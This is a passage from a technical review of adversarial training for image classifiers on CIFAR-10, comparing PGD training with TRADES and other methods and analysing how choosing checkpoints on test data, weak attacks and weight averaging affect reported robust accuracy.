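Under PGD-40, PGD training and TRADES are 0.02 points apart. The stronger attacks reduce the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy more, which puts TRADES ahead. With extra data, PGD training is 0.35 points ahead under PGD-40 but 1.04 points behind under the stronger mixture of attacks.

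Pang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. On the WRN-34-10 with heavier weight decay and train mode, TRADES leads PGD training by 0.81 points under PGD-10 and by 1.64 under AutoAttack. A comparison that relies on PGD attacks alone, as the 2020 one did, therefore tends to make PGD training look better relative to TRADES. The mismatched weight decay also favoured PGD training.

Weak attacks can also favour a new method over PGD training. In the third row, training on attacks built with the margin loss gives the highest PGD-40 score in the table but the lowest score under the stronger attacks. Similarly, a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and extra data scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger mixture of attacks. Someone comparing MART with PGD training under PGD-20 could have reported a large improvement that mostly didn't exist.

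### Closing the gap with other changes

Even if TRADES does outperform PGD training, its loss function may not be essential to the gain. TRADES gives up some clean accuracy for robustness, and PGD training can make a similar trade if the training attack has a larger perturbation limit than the test attack. Gowal and colleagues raised the training limit from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255. PGD training then reached 51.81% robust accuracy and 83.60% clean accuracy, compared with 51.91% and 82.74% for TRADES.

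This leaves a 0.1-point difference in robustness, with PGD training 0.9 points better on clean images. TRADES gained little from a larger limit, possibly because its loss already manages this trade-off. The adjustment worked less well with extra data. PGD training at the larger limit reached 58.77%, still behind TRADES at 59.45%.

Without extra data, weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 1.41 points, about as much as the 1.11 points gained by switching to the TRADES loss. A paper that adds weight averaging to a new method but not to its PGD baseline could therefore report a gain as large as that from TRADES, even if its loss were no better than the baseline's. The two changes can also be combined, as Gowal and colleagues did in their best networks.

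### How far the 2020 claim holds

Zhang and colleagues first reported a 9.6-point lead for TRADES over a PGD network trained to the end of a long schedule. Early stopping removed most of that lead. In Rice and colleagues' own PGD run, choosing the best checkpoint instead of the final ones improved the result by 8.2 points. TRADES still leads by about one to two points on Wide ResNets, and by less than half a point on a ResNet-18, when both methods use the same weight decay and checkpoint selection rule and the attack is strong.

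Weight decay accounts for some of the improvement credited to early stopping. With Mądry and colleagues' lighter weight decay, Pang and colleagues' best PGD checkpoint scored 48.72% under AutoAttack, 4.7 points above Mądry and colleagues' released network but 4.4 below the released TRADES network. Early stopping with the original weight decay would therefore not have matched TRADES, and the heavier weight decay closed most of the remaining gap.

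The claim that early-stopped PGD training matches newer methods is safe, and even too cautious, for the methods that AutoAttack showed to be weak. It is untested for feature denoising. It is fair for TRADES if a difference of one or two points doesn't matter to the reader, but many papers on adversarial training claim improvements of that size.

### Retests since 2025 and the best results on CIFAR-10

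More recent comparisons still include PGD training, often in improved form. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) tests a method that blends the weights from successive epochs against PGD training, TRADES, MART and MAIL. It reports the best and final checkpoints for each method, so readers can compare best with best and final with final. On a ResNet-18, the new method beats the best baseline under AutoAttack by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 points on three data sets. The smallest of these gains is no larger than the ResNet-18 difference between PGD training and TRADES in Pang and colleagues' runs.

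Pan (2026) compared fast methods, which need less computation than PGD training, on a ResNet-18 with checkpoints chosen on validation images. Pan's own method averaged 50.45 ± 0.20% under AutoAttack over four runs, 0.46 points above the best published fast method. Only PGD training with weight averaging scored higher, and it needed several times the computation. Under a second strong attack, it and Pan's method were within 0.1 points of each other. Pan took the baseline scores from an existing benchmark without rerunning the methods, and PGD training without weight averaging scored only 44.33% in that benchmark. Six years earlier, Pang and colleagues had reached 48.51% with a ResNet-18 and no weight averaging, so the 44.33% baseline is probably well below what PGD training can achieve.

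The highest scores on CIFAR-10 now depend much more on data and network size than on the choice between PGD training and TRADES. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks networks by AutoAttack and also records lower scores from other attacks. In 2021 its top CIFAR-10 entry had 66.58% robust accuracy with extra real images, and another had 64.64% with a million synthetic ones. A later copy of the table on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, apparently from 2024, has two entries at 71.07% and 70.69%. Both used 50 million synthetic images and very large networks. Newer entries may have passed them since.

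In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, half a million extra images raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 7.6 points, and moving from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-34-20 added 2.1, compared with 1.1 for switching to TRADES. Going from 500,000 extra images to a million, however, lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points, probably because the added images resembled CIFAR-10 less closely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews later work in which robustness rose with network size and with the amount and quality of synthetic data. In that work, robustness is expected to plateau near 90%, partly because even people cannot clearly recognize the original class of some attacked images.

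Top-ranked models still need to be tested with strong attacks. MeanSparse, a 2024 entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, adds an operation to the network that then ranked first. It scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.66% for the original network, but fell to 42.25% under an attack adapted to the new operation.

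## Choosing the checkpoint on test data or on held-out data

Many of the best-checkpoint scores quoted so far are the highest test scores reached during a run, which means researchers used the same images to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. Rice and colleagues warn that this "leaks test set information", although most of the best-checkpoint figures in their own tables were obtained this way. The alternative is to choose the checkpoint on validation images and use the test images only to evaluate the chosen checkpoint.

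### Three reasons for a high score

The measured robust accuracy of the checkpoint saved after epoch $t$ has three parts:

$$A_t = s_t + w_t + e_t$$

The trend $s_t$ is the smooth curve that rises after a learning-rate cut and later declines. The fluctuation $w_t$ is the amount by which this checkpoint is better or worse than the trend, since every epoch of updates moves the weights a little. Their sum is the checkpoint's true robust accuracy, meaning its robust accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The sampling error $e_t$ is the difference between that true value and the score on the 10,000 test images.

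The highest score in a run usually comes from an epoch at which the trend, the fluctuation and the sampling error are all favourable. The first two belong to the saved network, so it will also do better on new images, and a researcher can legitimately find such a network with held-out data. The sampling error depends on the particular test images, so any advantage from it disappears on another set.

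Selection bias is the average sampling error in the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy. It is positive if the researcher chooses the checkpoint on the test images, and zero if the researcher uses separate validation images, because the sampling error is then as likely to be negative as positive.

### How large the bias can be

With $N$ test images and a true robust accuracy $p$, the standard error of a score is

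$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

for an accuracy of 55%. Suppose a run has $n$ equally good checkpoints, so that the highest score wins by sampling error alone. The errors are close to normally distributed, and for any positive number $\lambda$

$$e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\max_t e_t]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_t e_t}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_t}\big] \;=\; n\, e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

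Taking logarithms and choosing the $\lambda$ that makes the result smallest gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_t e_t\big] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

For 200 checkpoints the square root is 3.26, so the expected excess is at most about 1.6 points. It would be about 1.4 points if the errors were independent.

The errors are far from independent, because every checkpoint is tested on the same images. If the test set contains many easy images, all 200 scores rise together and the choice between them does not change. Which of two checkpoints looks better depends only on the images where exactly one of them resists the attack. If these make up a fraction $d$ of the images and the two checkpoints are equally good overall, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{d/N}$. With $d$ at 10%, that is 0.32 points, compared with 0.70 if the two scores were independent.

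A real run also has fewer than 200 serious candidates. Robust overfitting rules out most of them, since a checkpoint five points below the peak will not be selected through sampling error. The table shows the expected excess for several numbers of equally good candidates. The 10% is an assumption for illustration.

| Equally good candidates | Independent errors | Any two differ on 10% of images |
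|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

Real differences between checkpoints lower the bias further, because the highest-scoring checkpoint then scores highest partly because it is better. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run with a Wide ResNet, scores over the last five epochs had a spread of about 0.4 points. Under the 10% assumption, sampling error that differs between checkpoints would account for a spread of only 0.22 points, or about 30% of the variance. On new images, the top checkpoint would therefore lose about 30% of its lead over its neighbours on average. For 20 candidates, this reduces the bias from 0.4 points to a little over 0.2.

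### Choosing over settings and seeds

Researchers often choose among training settings and random seeds as well as epochs. A search over 12 settings with 200 checkpoints each has 2,400 candidates, which raises the upper bound from 1.6 points to 2.0. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The kind of candidate probably has the bigger effect. Two networks trained separately are likely to differ on more images than two neighbouring checkpoints from one run. If the share of images on which they differ doubles, the sampling error in the difference between their scores grows by a factor of 1.4. Separate runs also add serious candidates, since each run has its own peak.

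Choosing the best seed also overstates a method's performance, and held-out data does not solve this problem. The standard deviation across Gowal and colleagues' ten PGD training runs was 0.23 points, so the best of the ten would typically score about 0.35 points above the average. Much of that advantage may be real for that one network, and someone who downloads it will benefit, but someone who trains a new network with the same method should expect the average. A paper that makes a claim about a method therefore needs to report the average over seeds, even if it chose every checkpoint on validation images.

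### What the hold-out experiment found

Rice and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing a checkpoint. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on the rest. The checkpoint they chose on the held-out images had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, and the checkpoint with the highest test score had 53.3%. The validation curve followed the test curve closely throughout the run.

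The difference of 0.2 points amounts to 20 test images. The gap between the best and final checkpoints is several points on the same kind of network, so choosing the checkpoint on validation images instead of test images keeps nearly all the benefit of early stopping. Rice and colleagues concluded that choosing the best checkpoint does not seem to overfit the test set significantly, and noted that Recht and colleagues had found the same for ordinary training.

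The 0.2-point difference can include more than selection bias. Within one run, the checkpoint chosen on validation images can never beat the highest test score, so the difference is always zero or more. It also includes any real loss from choosing with 1,000 images instead of 10,000, because the smaller set is more likely to miss the best network. It is unclear from the paper whether the 53.3% comes from the same run or from one trained on all 50,000 images. If it comes from another run, the difference also includes the effects of training on less data and of variation between runs.

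A single run is not enough to estimate how much the difference varies either. Another seed might have given 0.0 or 0.6 points, and the result could change with the data set, the network or the training method. The experiment makes a bias of two points very unlikely for this kind of run, but it is not precise enough to distinguish a bias of 0.1 points from one of 0.4.

### When a few tenths of a point matter

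The bias from choosing a checkpoint on test data cancels out of a comparison when both methods receive it equally, but when only one does, the claimed gain includes the whole bias. This happens when researchers report the highest test score for their own method and copy a baseline score from a checkpoint chosen on validation images. Unequal tuning has a similar effect, for instance when researchers try ten settings of the new method and one of the old.

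A bias of 0.2 to 0.4 points would hardly affect a claimed gain of five points. But TRADES leads PGD training by only 0.45 points on a ResNet-18 in Pang and colleagues' experiments, and some of the recent gains described above are between 0.4 and 0.5 points. In Rice and colleagues' tests, mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, peaked at 53.7% on the test set, 0.4 points above plain PGD training. They tried a range of mixup settings, so picking the best test-set result could explain much of that difference.

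Using the highest test score for both methods can still bias the comparison. A method with a sharp peak may have five serious candidates for the highest score, while a method whose robust accuracy stays level after its peak may have 100. Under the assumptions of the table, the expected excess would be 0.26 points for the first method and 0.56 for the second, so the second would appear 0.3 points better even if both had the same true peak.

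Stopping at a preset epoch does not always avoid using test data to choose the checkpoint. Rice and colleagues describe the published TRADES score as relying on the best test performance of an earlier checkpoint, although the released code stops at epoch 76. If the developers chose that epoch after looking at test scores, they still used test data. The bias would be smaller than in a search over every epoch of each new run, because a run with another seed stops at epoch 76 regardless of its scores.

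### Choosing on validation images, step by step

Gowal and colleagues' protocol avoids choosing checkpoints on the test set:

1. Before training, they set aside 1,024 images that are in neither the training set nor the test set.
2. During training, they attacked these images with PGD-40 and measured the robust accuracy of the current network. The attack has to run again for each checkpoint, because a change that fools one network may not fool the next.
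3. They kept the weights with the highest validation score so far, and replaced them only when a later network scored higher.
4. They trained two networks for each setting, because adversarial training is noisier than ordinary training, and kept the one with the higher validation score.
5. They tested that network on all 10,000 test images with a stronger mixture of attacks.

How often to repeat the second step depends on how quickly robust accuracy changes. In the ResNet-18 log described earlier, it peaked five epochs after the learning-rate cut and had fallen almost two points 11 epochs later. Checking every ten epochs could easily miss such a peak. The peak can also come long after the first learning-rate cut. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 took about 90 minutes to train, with the first cut halfway through, and reached its highest validation accuracy after about 75 minutes. A rule that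 stopped soon after the first cut would have missed that peak.

Checking after every epoch adds only about 8% to the training computation, even with 40 attack steps. PGD-40 on 1,024 images takes about 41,000 gradient calculations, compared with about 540,000 for an epoch of PGD-10 training.

The final test is much slower. In tests by Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU to evaluate one WRN-28-10 model. At that rate, running it on all 200 checkpoints of a run would take more than three months.

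Gowal and colleagues' final mixture runs Auto-PGD with two different losses, each with five restarts of 100 steps, and then MultiTargeted, which targets the wrong classes one at a time, with ten restarts of 200 steps. On two networks released by other groups, this mixture gave 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% under AutoAttack, so the choice between these two final tests hardly matters. AutoAttack's random starting points also have little effect. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation was below 0.02 points every time.

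The protocol still leaves one way that test data could have influenced selection. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks and published test scores for the settings they compared. If they used those scores to help decide which settings to combine in their best networks, the final results contain some selection bias, though it would be small compared with the 3.46 points by which they beat the previous record for training without extra data.

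### Noisy hold-outs and lost training images

A validation set of 1,024 images can easily reveal an eight-point decline in robust accuracy, but it is too small to reliably rank two checkpoints that are half a point apart. At 55% robust accuracy, the standard error of one validation score is about 1.6 points. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point.

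This noise does limited harm. Choosing the worse of two checkpoints half a point apart loses half a point, and the chosen checkpoint's test score is still unbiased. The ten repeated runs give some evidence of this. Each used early stopping on the small validation set, and their test scores had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, which includes variation from both training and poor checkpoint choices.

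In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose their best checkpoints by robust accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, measured on what they call a small validation subset. They acknowledged that this "may introduce checkpoint-selection bias". In six of the 60 runs in their main CIFAR-10 tables, the "best" checkpoint was less robust on the test set than the last one, even under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit. Most of these differences were about a point or less, but the largest, for a vision transformer, was 4.3 points (9.2% against 13.5%). Noise in the small subset is a likely cause, though infrequent checks during training could have the same effect. A "best" score chosen this way can understate what a run achieved, which would be unfair to a baseline.

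More validation images reduce the noise but leave fewer for training. Holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images removes 2% of the training set, and holding out 5,000 removes 10%. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 lowers the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints from about one point to 0.45, under the earlier 10% assumption. In a fair comparison, the same images are held out for both methods. If a new method is trained on 45,000 images and the copied baseline result used 50,000, the comparison favours the baseline.

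A researcher could find the best epoch with a validation set and then train again on all 50,000 images, stopping at that epoch. This returns the validation images to training, but the second run may peak at a different epoch, and no validation images are left to check whether it does.

Researchers should not report the winning validation score as the result, because they chose the checkpoint for its high score on those images. However, a gap between validation and test scores does not always measure selection bias. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained VGG-16 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and held out 5,000 for validation. All 15 networks in their results had higher clean accuracy on the validation images than on the test images, by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

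Selection does not seem to explain most of that gap. The average gap was 1.2 points for the seven networks picked for their robust accuracy and 0.9 points for the other eight, which were an ordinary baseline and networks picked for their clean accuracy. The held-out images were probably a little easier than the test images for every network. This raises all the candidates' scores together, so it does little harm to the choice between them.

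### Weak attacks can select the wrong network

Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images removes the selection bias that comes from choosing it on test images, but it does not correct for a weak attack. Some networks have gradients that lead an attack away from the changes that would fool them. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look more robust than it is. Researchers who choose checkpoints by their score under a weak attack will tend to favour such networks.

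Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking against PGD-20. Their most extreme case is the WRN-70-16 mentioned earlier, which has 71% accuracy under PGD-20 and 61% under the stronger mixture. Someone selecting by PGD-20 accuracy would choose it over a network with 70% under PGD-20 and 65% under the mixture. More validation images would not help, because the 10-point error comes from the attack, not the sample.

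Brooks and colleagues compared several losses that try to increase the distance between each image and the nearest point at which the network changes its prediction, and their results show how badly a choice between methods can go wrong. Within each run, they used PGD-20 on 1,024 validation images for early stopping. They then compared settings using Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives test results for two of the chosen networks.

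| Training loss | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple distance estimate, with an exponential penalty | 49.26% | 0.13% | 83.60% |
| DyART, a more complex method | 33.52% | 33.24% | 72.81% |

Under Auto-PGD alone, the simple loss appears to beat DyART by almost 16 points, and it also has better clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it has almost no robustness, while DyART loses only 0.3 points. Brooks and colleagues do not say why Auto-PGD failed. The simple loss may have produced very large outputs, which can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish.

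Running a stronger attack on a few checkpoints would have exposed the problem before the final test. A researcher can use PGD to narrow 200 checkpoints down to three or four and then run AutoAttack on those, still using only validation images. At the speed Croce and colleagues report, AutoAttack would take about 1.2 hours per checkpoint on 1,024 images for a WRN-28-10. This works only if the shortlist contains at least one robust network. When a training method masks gradients throughout a run, the robust checkpoints can rank too low under PGD to make the shortlist, so the attack used for monitoring also needs to be fairly strong.

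### Selecting against several kinds of attack

A checkpoint can also look good because the validation attack covers only one kind of change. A network that resists attacks within an $\ell_\infty$ limit may fail under an $\ell_2$ limit or an $\ell_1$ limit, which restricts the sum of absolute changes. Union robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network resists every kind of attack in a chosen set.

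Yan and colleagues studied Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of weight updates so that no direction in it dominates. They trained a WRN-34-20 with Muon on CIFAR-10, using $\ell_1$ attacks on some batches and $\ell_\infty$ attacks on others. Between the checkpoint they chose and the end of training, the network changed as follows:

| Test accuracy | Chosen checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Change |
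|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.41% | 86.51% | +10.10 points |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 39.99% | 37.87% | −2.12 points |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 61.22% | 61.69% | +0.47 points |
| $\ell_1$ attack | 47.68% | 11.10% | −36.58 points |
| Union | 39.15% | 11.10% | −28.05 points |

Someone who monitored only the $\ell_\infty$ attack would have seen robust accuracy fall by two points and a large gain in clean accuracy. But union accuracy fell by 28 points, because the network lost most of its resistance to $\ell_1$ attacks. Selecting by $\ell_\infty$ accuracy kept the better checkpoint in this run, though the difference was only 2.1 points, and a small validation set could have reversed the ranking.

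Yan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by union robust accuracy on validation images when a network has to resist several kinds of attack. This requires no extra training, as they point out, but each check takes longer because it has to run every kind of attack. They did not test the recommendation, since they chose all their own checkpoints by $\ell_\infty$ accuracy. The WRN-34-20 result comes from a single run, and the paper's tables contain at least one error: for one vision transformer, the union accuracy is higher than the $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, which is impossible. The argument for the recommendation doesn't depend on the exact figures, though, because if the final test measures union accuracy, choosing checkpoints by any other measure can miss a collapse in it.

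### RobustBench's rules and recent practice

RobustBench has no rule about how developers choose the checkpoint they submit. Under the conditions in Croce and colleagues' paper, a model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Its developers must also describe the method in a public paper and share the checkpoint with the benchmark's maintainers. The maintainers can temporarily list an entry without a checkpoint, but they mark it as unverified.

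The record for each entry has no place for this information either. The example in Croce and colleagues' submission instructions lists the architecture, the perturbation limit, any use of additional data, and the clean, reported and AutoAttack accuracies, but not the images or the attack used to select the checkpoint.

The maintainers rerun AutoAttack themselves, which guards against mistakes and false claims but not against selection bias, because they use the same 10,000 public test images as the developers. If a developer tried many checkpoints on those images and submitted the one with the highest score, the maintainers' run would reproduce the inflated score. Croce and colleagues also worry that new defences may adapt too closely to AutoAttack, and they invite other researchers to submit results from different attacks. A different attack on the same images would not remove the selection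 bias.

A small bias can change the order of close neighbours in the ranking, though not the broad differences. A 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 table lists 75 adversarially robust networks, from 73.71% down to 41.44% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Rice and colleagues measured a difference of 0.2 points between the two ways of choosing the checkpoint, and 31 of the 74 pairs of neighbours in the table are closer than that.

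Several recent papers do choose on held-out images. The table compares their procedures with the two from 2020.

| Study | Images used to choose | Attack used to choose | Strongest final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, hold-out run (2020) | 1,000 held-out images | PGD-10 | PGD-10 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 1,024 held-out images | PGD-40 | AutoAttack-style mixture |
| Brooks and colleagues (2025) | 1,024 of 5,000 held-out images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
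| Yan and colleagues (2026) | A small validation subset | $\ell_\infty$ attack only | Attacks under three limits; AutoAttack for some networks |
| Pan (2026) | Held-out images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |

These papers are too few to show how common the practice is, and their descriptions are not always clear. Brooks and colleagues write that they chose settings by validation accuracy, but the caption of their results table describes the chosen networks as those with the highest accuracy on the test set. The caption may just be loosely worded.

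The word "validation" can be misleading for ImageNet, because researchers usually use its official validation set of 50,000 images as the test set. RobustBench, for example, scores ImageNet networks on a fixed sample of 5,000 of these images. Researchers who choose an ImageNet checkpoint on "the validation set" and report accuracy on the same set have therefore chosen it on their test data. To avoid this, they would have to hold out some of the training images, as they would for CIFAR-10.

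## Methods that reduce the decline, and how to read their results

Many methods aim to stop robust accuracy from falling after its peak, which would remove the need to search a run for its best checkpoint. Their papers usually report scores at both the best and final checkpoints, and the two scores can support very different conclusions.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, perturbed the network's weights as well as the images during training. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, introduced BETA-AT, which builds the training attacks with a different loss. Dong, Xu and colleagues, as described earlier, had two networks filter out suspect training images for each other. All three groups compared their method with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using 18-layer residual networks.

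| Method | Attack | Best checkpoint, PGD training → method | Final checkpoint, PGD training → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | PGD-20 | 52.79% → 55.39% | 44.44% → 54.73% |
| BETA-AT | PGD-40 | 45.91% → 45.22% | 39.45% → 45.00% |
| Filtering | PGD-10 | 52.6% → 51.3% | 44.9% → 50.5% |

Every method gains more than five points at the final checkpoint, but only weight perturbation gains anything at the best one. BETA-AT's best score is slightly below that of PGD training, and filtering's is 1.3 points below that of PGD training. A researcher who already keeps the best checkpoint would get a more robust network only from weight perturbation.

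Write $B$ and $F$ for the best and final scores, as before, and $G = B - F$ for the gap between them. The gain at the final checkpoint is then

$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} \;=\; \big(B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}\big) \;+\; \big(G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}}\big)$$

BETA-AT's gain over PGD training at the final checkpoint is 5.55 = −0.69 + 6.24, where −0.69 is the difference between the two methods' best checkpoints and 6.24 is the reduction in the gap between best and final checkpoints. The whole gain comes from the smaller gap, and early stopping would have recovered that part for PGD training too.

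A stricter test compares the new method's score at its final checkpoint with the old method's score at its best checkpoint. A method that passes this test does better than the old method with early stopping, and needs no checkpoint selection itself. Weight perturbation passes (54.73% against 52.79%), but BETA-AT (45.00% against 45.91%) and filtering (50.5% against 52.6%) do not.

### Weight penalties, cutout and mixup

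Rice and colleagues tried the standard remedies for overfitting on a pre-activation ResNet-18. An $\ell_1$ penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. An $\ell_2$ penalty uses the sum of their squares, which amounts to weight decay, and the plain runs already used a mild version of it. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. They also tried adding images from outside CIFAR-10. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. All accuracies are on test images, and the robust ones are measured with PGD-10.

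| Added to PGD training | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap in points | Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (early stopping) | 53.3% | – | – | 81.8% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 51.4% | 47.0 ± 0.4% | 4.4 | 84.6% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 8.8 or 5.0 | 85.1% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 2.1 | 83.6% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9 ± 1.3% | 2.8 | 81.0% |
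| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9 ± 4.3% | 6.9 | 82.8% |

Apart from the extra images, no remedy raised the best score by more than 0.4 points, and the $\ell_1$ penalty lowered it by 1.9. Each remedy was tried at several strengths, and these are the best results. With much stronger penalties the decline disappeared, but only because the network no longer fitted even its training images well. Its robust accuracy was then about equally low on training and test images. Wu and colleagues repeated the trials of cutout, mixup and the two penalties, and also found that none of them beat early stopping.

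The paper gives the final score with the $\ell_2$ penalty as 44.8% in the main text and 48.6% in the appendix. The appendix also prints a gap of 8.8 points, which fits the lower value. But the main text calls the $\ell_2$ penalty the best of the explicit penalties, which would be wrong if its final score were below the $\ell_1$ penalty's 47.0%. The best score is the same in both places, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with early stopping.

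Cutout overfits, even though its gap is smaller than mixup's. Its robust accuracy on test images fell steadily after the peak. With mixup, robust accuracy fluctuated more from epoch to epoch but tended to improve throughout the run, so most of the 2.8-point gap is the difference between an epoch that happened to score high and an average one. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether a method overfits or its accuracy just fluctuates.

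The clean accuracies in the last column suggest that the $\ell_2$ penalty also improves accuracy on unaltered images. At its best checkpoint, the network with the penalty was as robust as the plain one and 3.3 points more accurate on these images. This is a single run, and clean accuracy can change by a point or two within a few epochs, but a 3.3-point difference would be large for such a fluctuation.

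### Extra images

For the last row of the table, Rice and colleagues used 500,000 automatically labelled images from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. Each training batch was half CIFAR-10 images and half new images, so one pass through CIFAR-10 took twice the usual computation.

By its final score, this network is no better than early-stopped PGD training without the extra images (52.9% against 53.1% for the checkpoint chosen on validation images). Its best score is 6.5 points higher than the plain network's. Its smoothed curve is nearly flat, although the 6.9-point gap between its best and final scores would suggest severe robust overfitting. Individual epochs vary over a range of almost 10 points, even late in training. With a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the best of a dozen equally good epochs would typically be about 7 points above their average.

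Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a percentage point, so these fluctuations are real differences between the saved networks. Choosing a good checkpoint therefore matters here even though there is little or no decline to avoid.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trained a WRN-28-10 with and without the same kind of extra data. The extra data eliminated the robust overfitting that was obvious without it. Extra data is one of the few remedies that both remove the decline and clearly raise the peak, but comparing a method that uses it with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone is no longer a comparison of training methods.

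### Weight averaging

Weight averaging leaves training unchanged. Alongside the current weights $\theta$, the program keeps a second set $\theta'$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Researchers then test $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$. The decay rate $\tau$ is slightly below 1, and the weights from $k$ steps ago make up a share $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average. Rebuffi and colleagues used $\tau = 0.999$, so the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. With their batches of 512 images, an epoch has about 96 steps, so this is roughly the last ten epochs.

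One more epoch of training replaces only about 9% of this average. Fluctuations between neighbouring epochs largely cancel out, and stopping a few epochs too early or too late matters less than it does with the latest weights.

Weight averaging delays the decline without preventing it. Weights more than 3,000 steps old, or about 31 epochs, make up only 5% of the average. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate two-thirds of the way through, leaving about 133 epochs. Long before training ends, the average therefore consists almost entirely of weights from the period of overfitting. In their runs with ordinary augmentation, the averaged network's robust accuracy fell slowly after the cut, as this reasoning suggests.

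### Augmentation combined with averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that weight averaging would help more if the averaged weights were all about equally good. They therefore looked for an augmentation that kept robust accuracy steady after the learning-rate cut, even if it did not raise the peak. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another, did this. Without averaging, its best robust accuracy under PGD-40 was about the same as the baseline's, which pads each image by four pixels on every side and randomly crops it back to 32 by 32.

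CutMix combined with averaging was clearly better. The table gives robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 trained with the TRADES loss and tested with the strong mixture of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used. The CutMix score without averaging is calculated from a gain that Rebuffi and colleagues report for a pair of such networks.

| Augmentation | Latest weights | Averaged weights | Gain from averaging |
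|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 points |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 points |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | 4.97 points |

CutMix beats the baseline by 3.06 points with averaging but trails it by about a point without. Someone who tested it only without averaging would have discarded it, and Rice and colleagues had similarly concluded that cutout and mixup added nothing to early stopping.

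The 3.06 points are a gain in the best score. Rebuffi and colleagues used averaging in both methods and chose checkpoints on validation images, following Gowal and colleagues' protocol. The baseline may have been at a slight disadvantage. The main comparison used a decay rate of 0.999 for both methods, but the baseline did best at 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch.

They explain the effect by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. They took three checkpoints with about the same robust accuracy from one CutMix run. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two both classified correctly. Combining networks that fail on different images can correct many of these errors. Averaging the weights has a similar effect if the network's output is nearly linear in the weights,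 which they take to be approximately true after adversarial training. When robust accuracy is falling, averaging over a longer period adds variety but also includes more of the damaged weights.

Their direct test of ensembles supports this. Two CutMix networks, trained separately and without weight averaging, reached 56.35% when their predictions were averaged, 3.82 points more than one network alone.

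The first row of the table fits this explanation less well. Training without augmentation should overfit most and so benefit least from averaging, yet it gained the most. The explanation may still hold for the comparison between CutMix and cropping, but averaging evidently does something else for a network that overfits badly. Without averaging, ordinary cropping raised robust accuracy by 11.4 points over no augmentation, so the finding that augmentation "does not help" applies only to augmentation added to cropping.

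The benefit of CutMix depends on the network and the data:

| Data set and network | Padding and cropping | CutMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.76 points |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.56 points |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 points |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | 1.75 points |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | 0.49 points |

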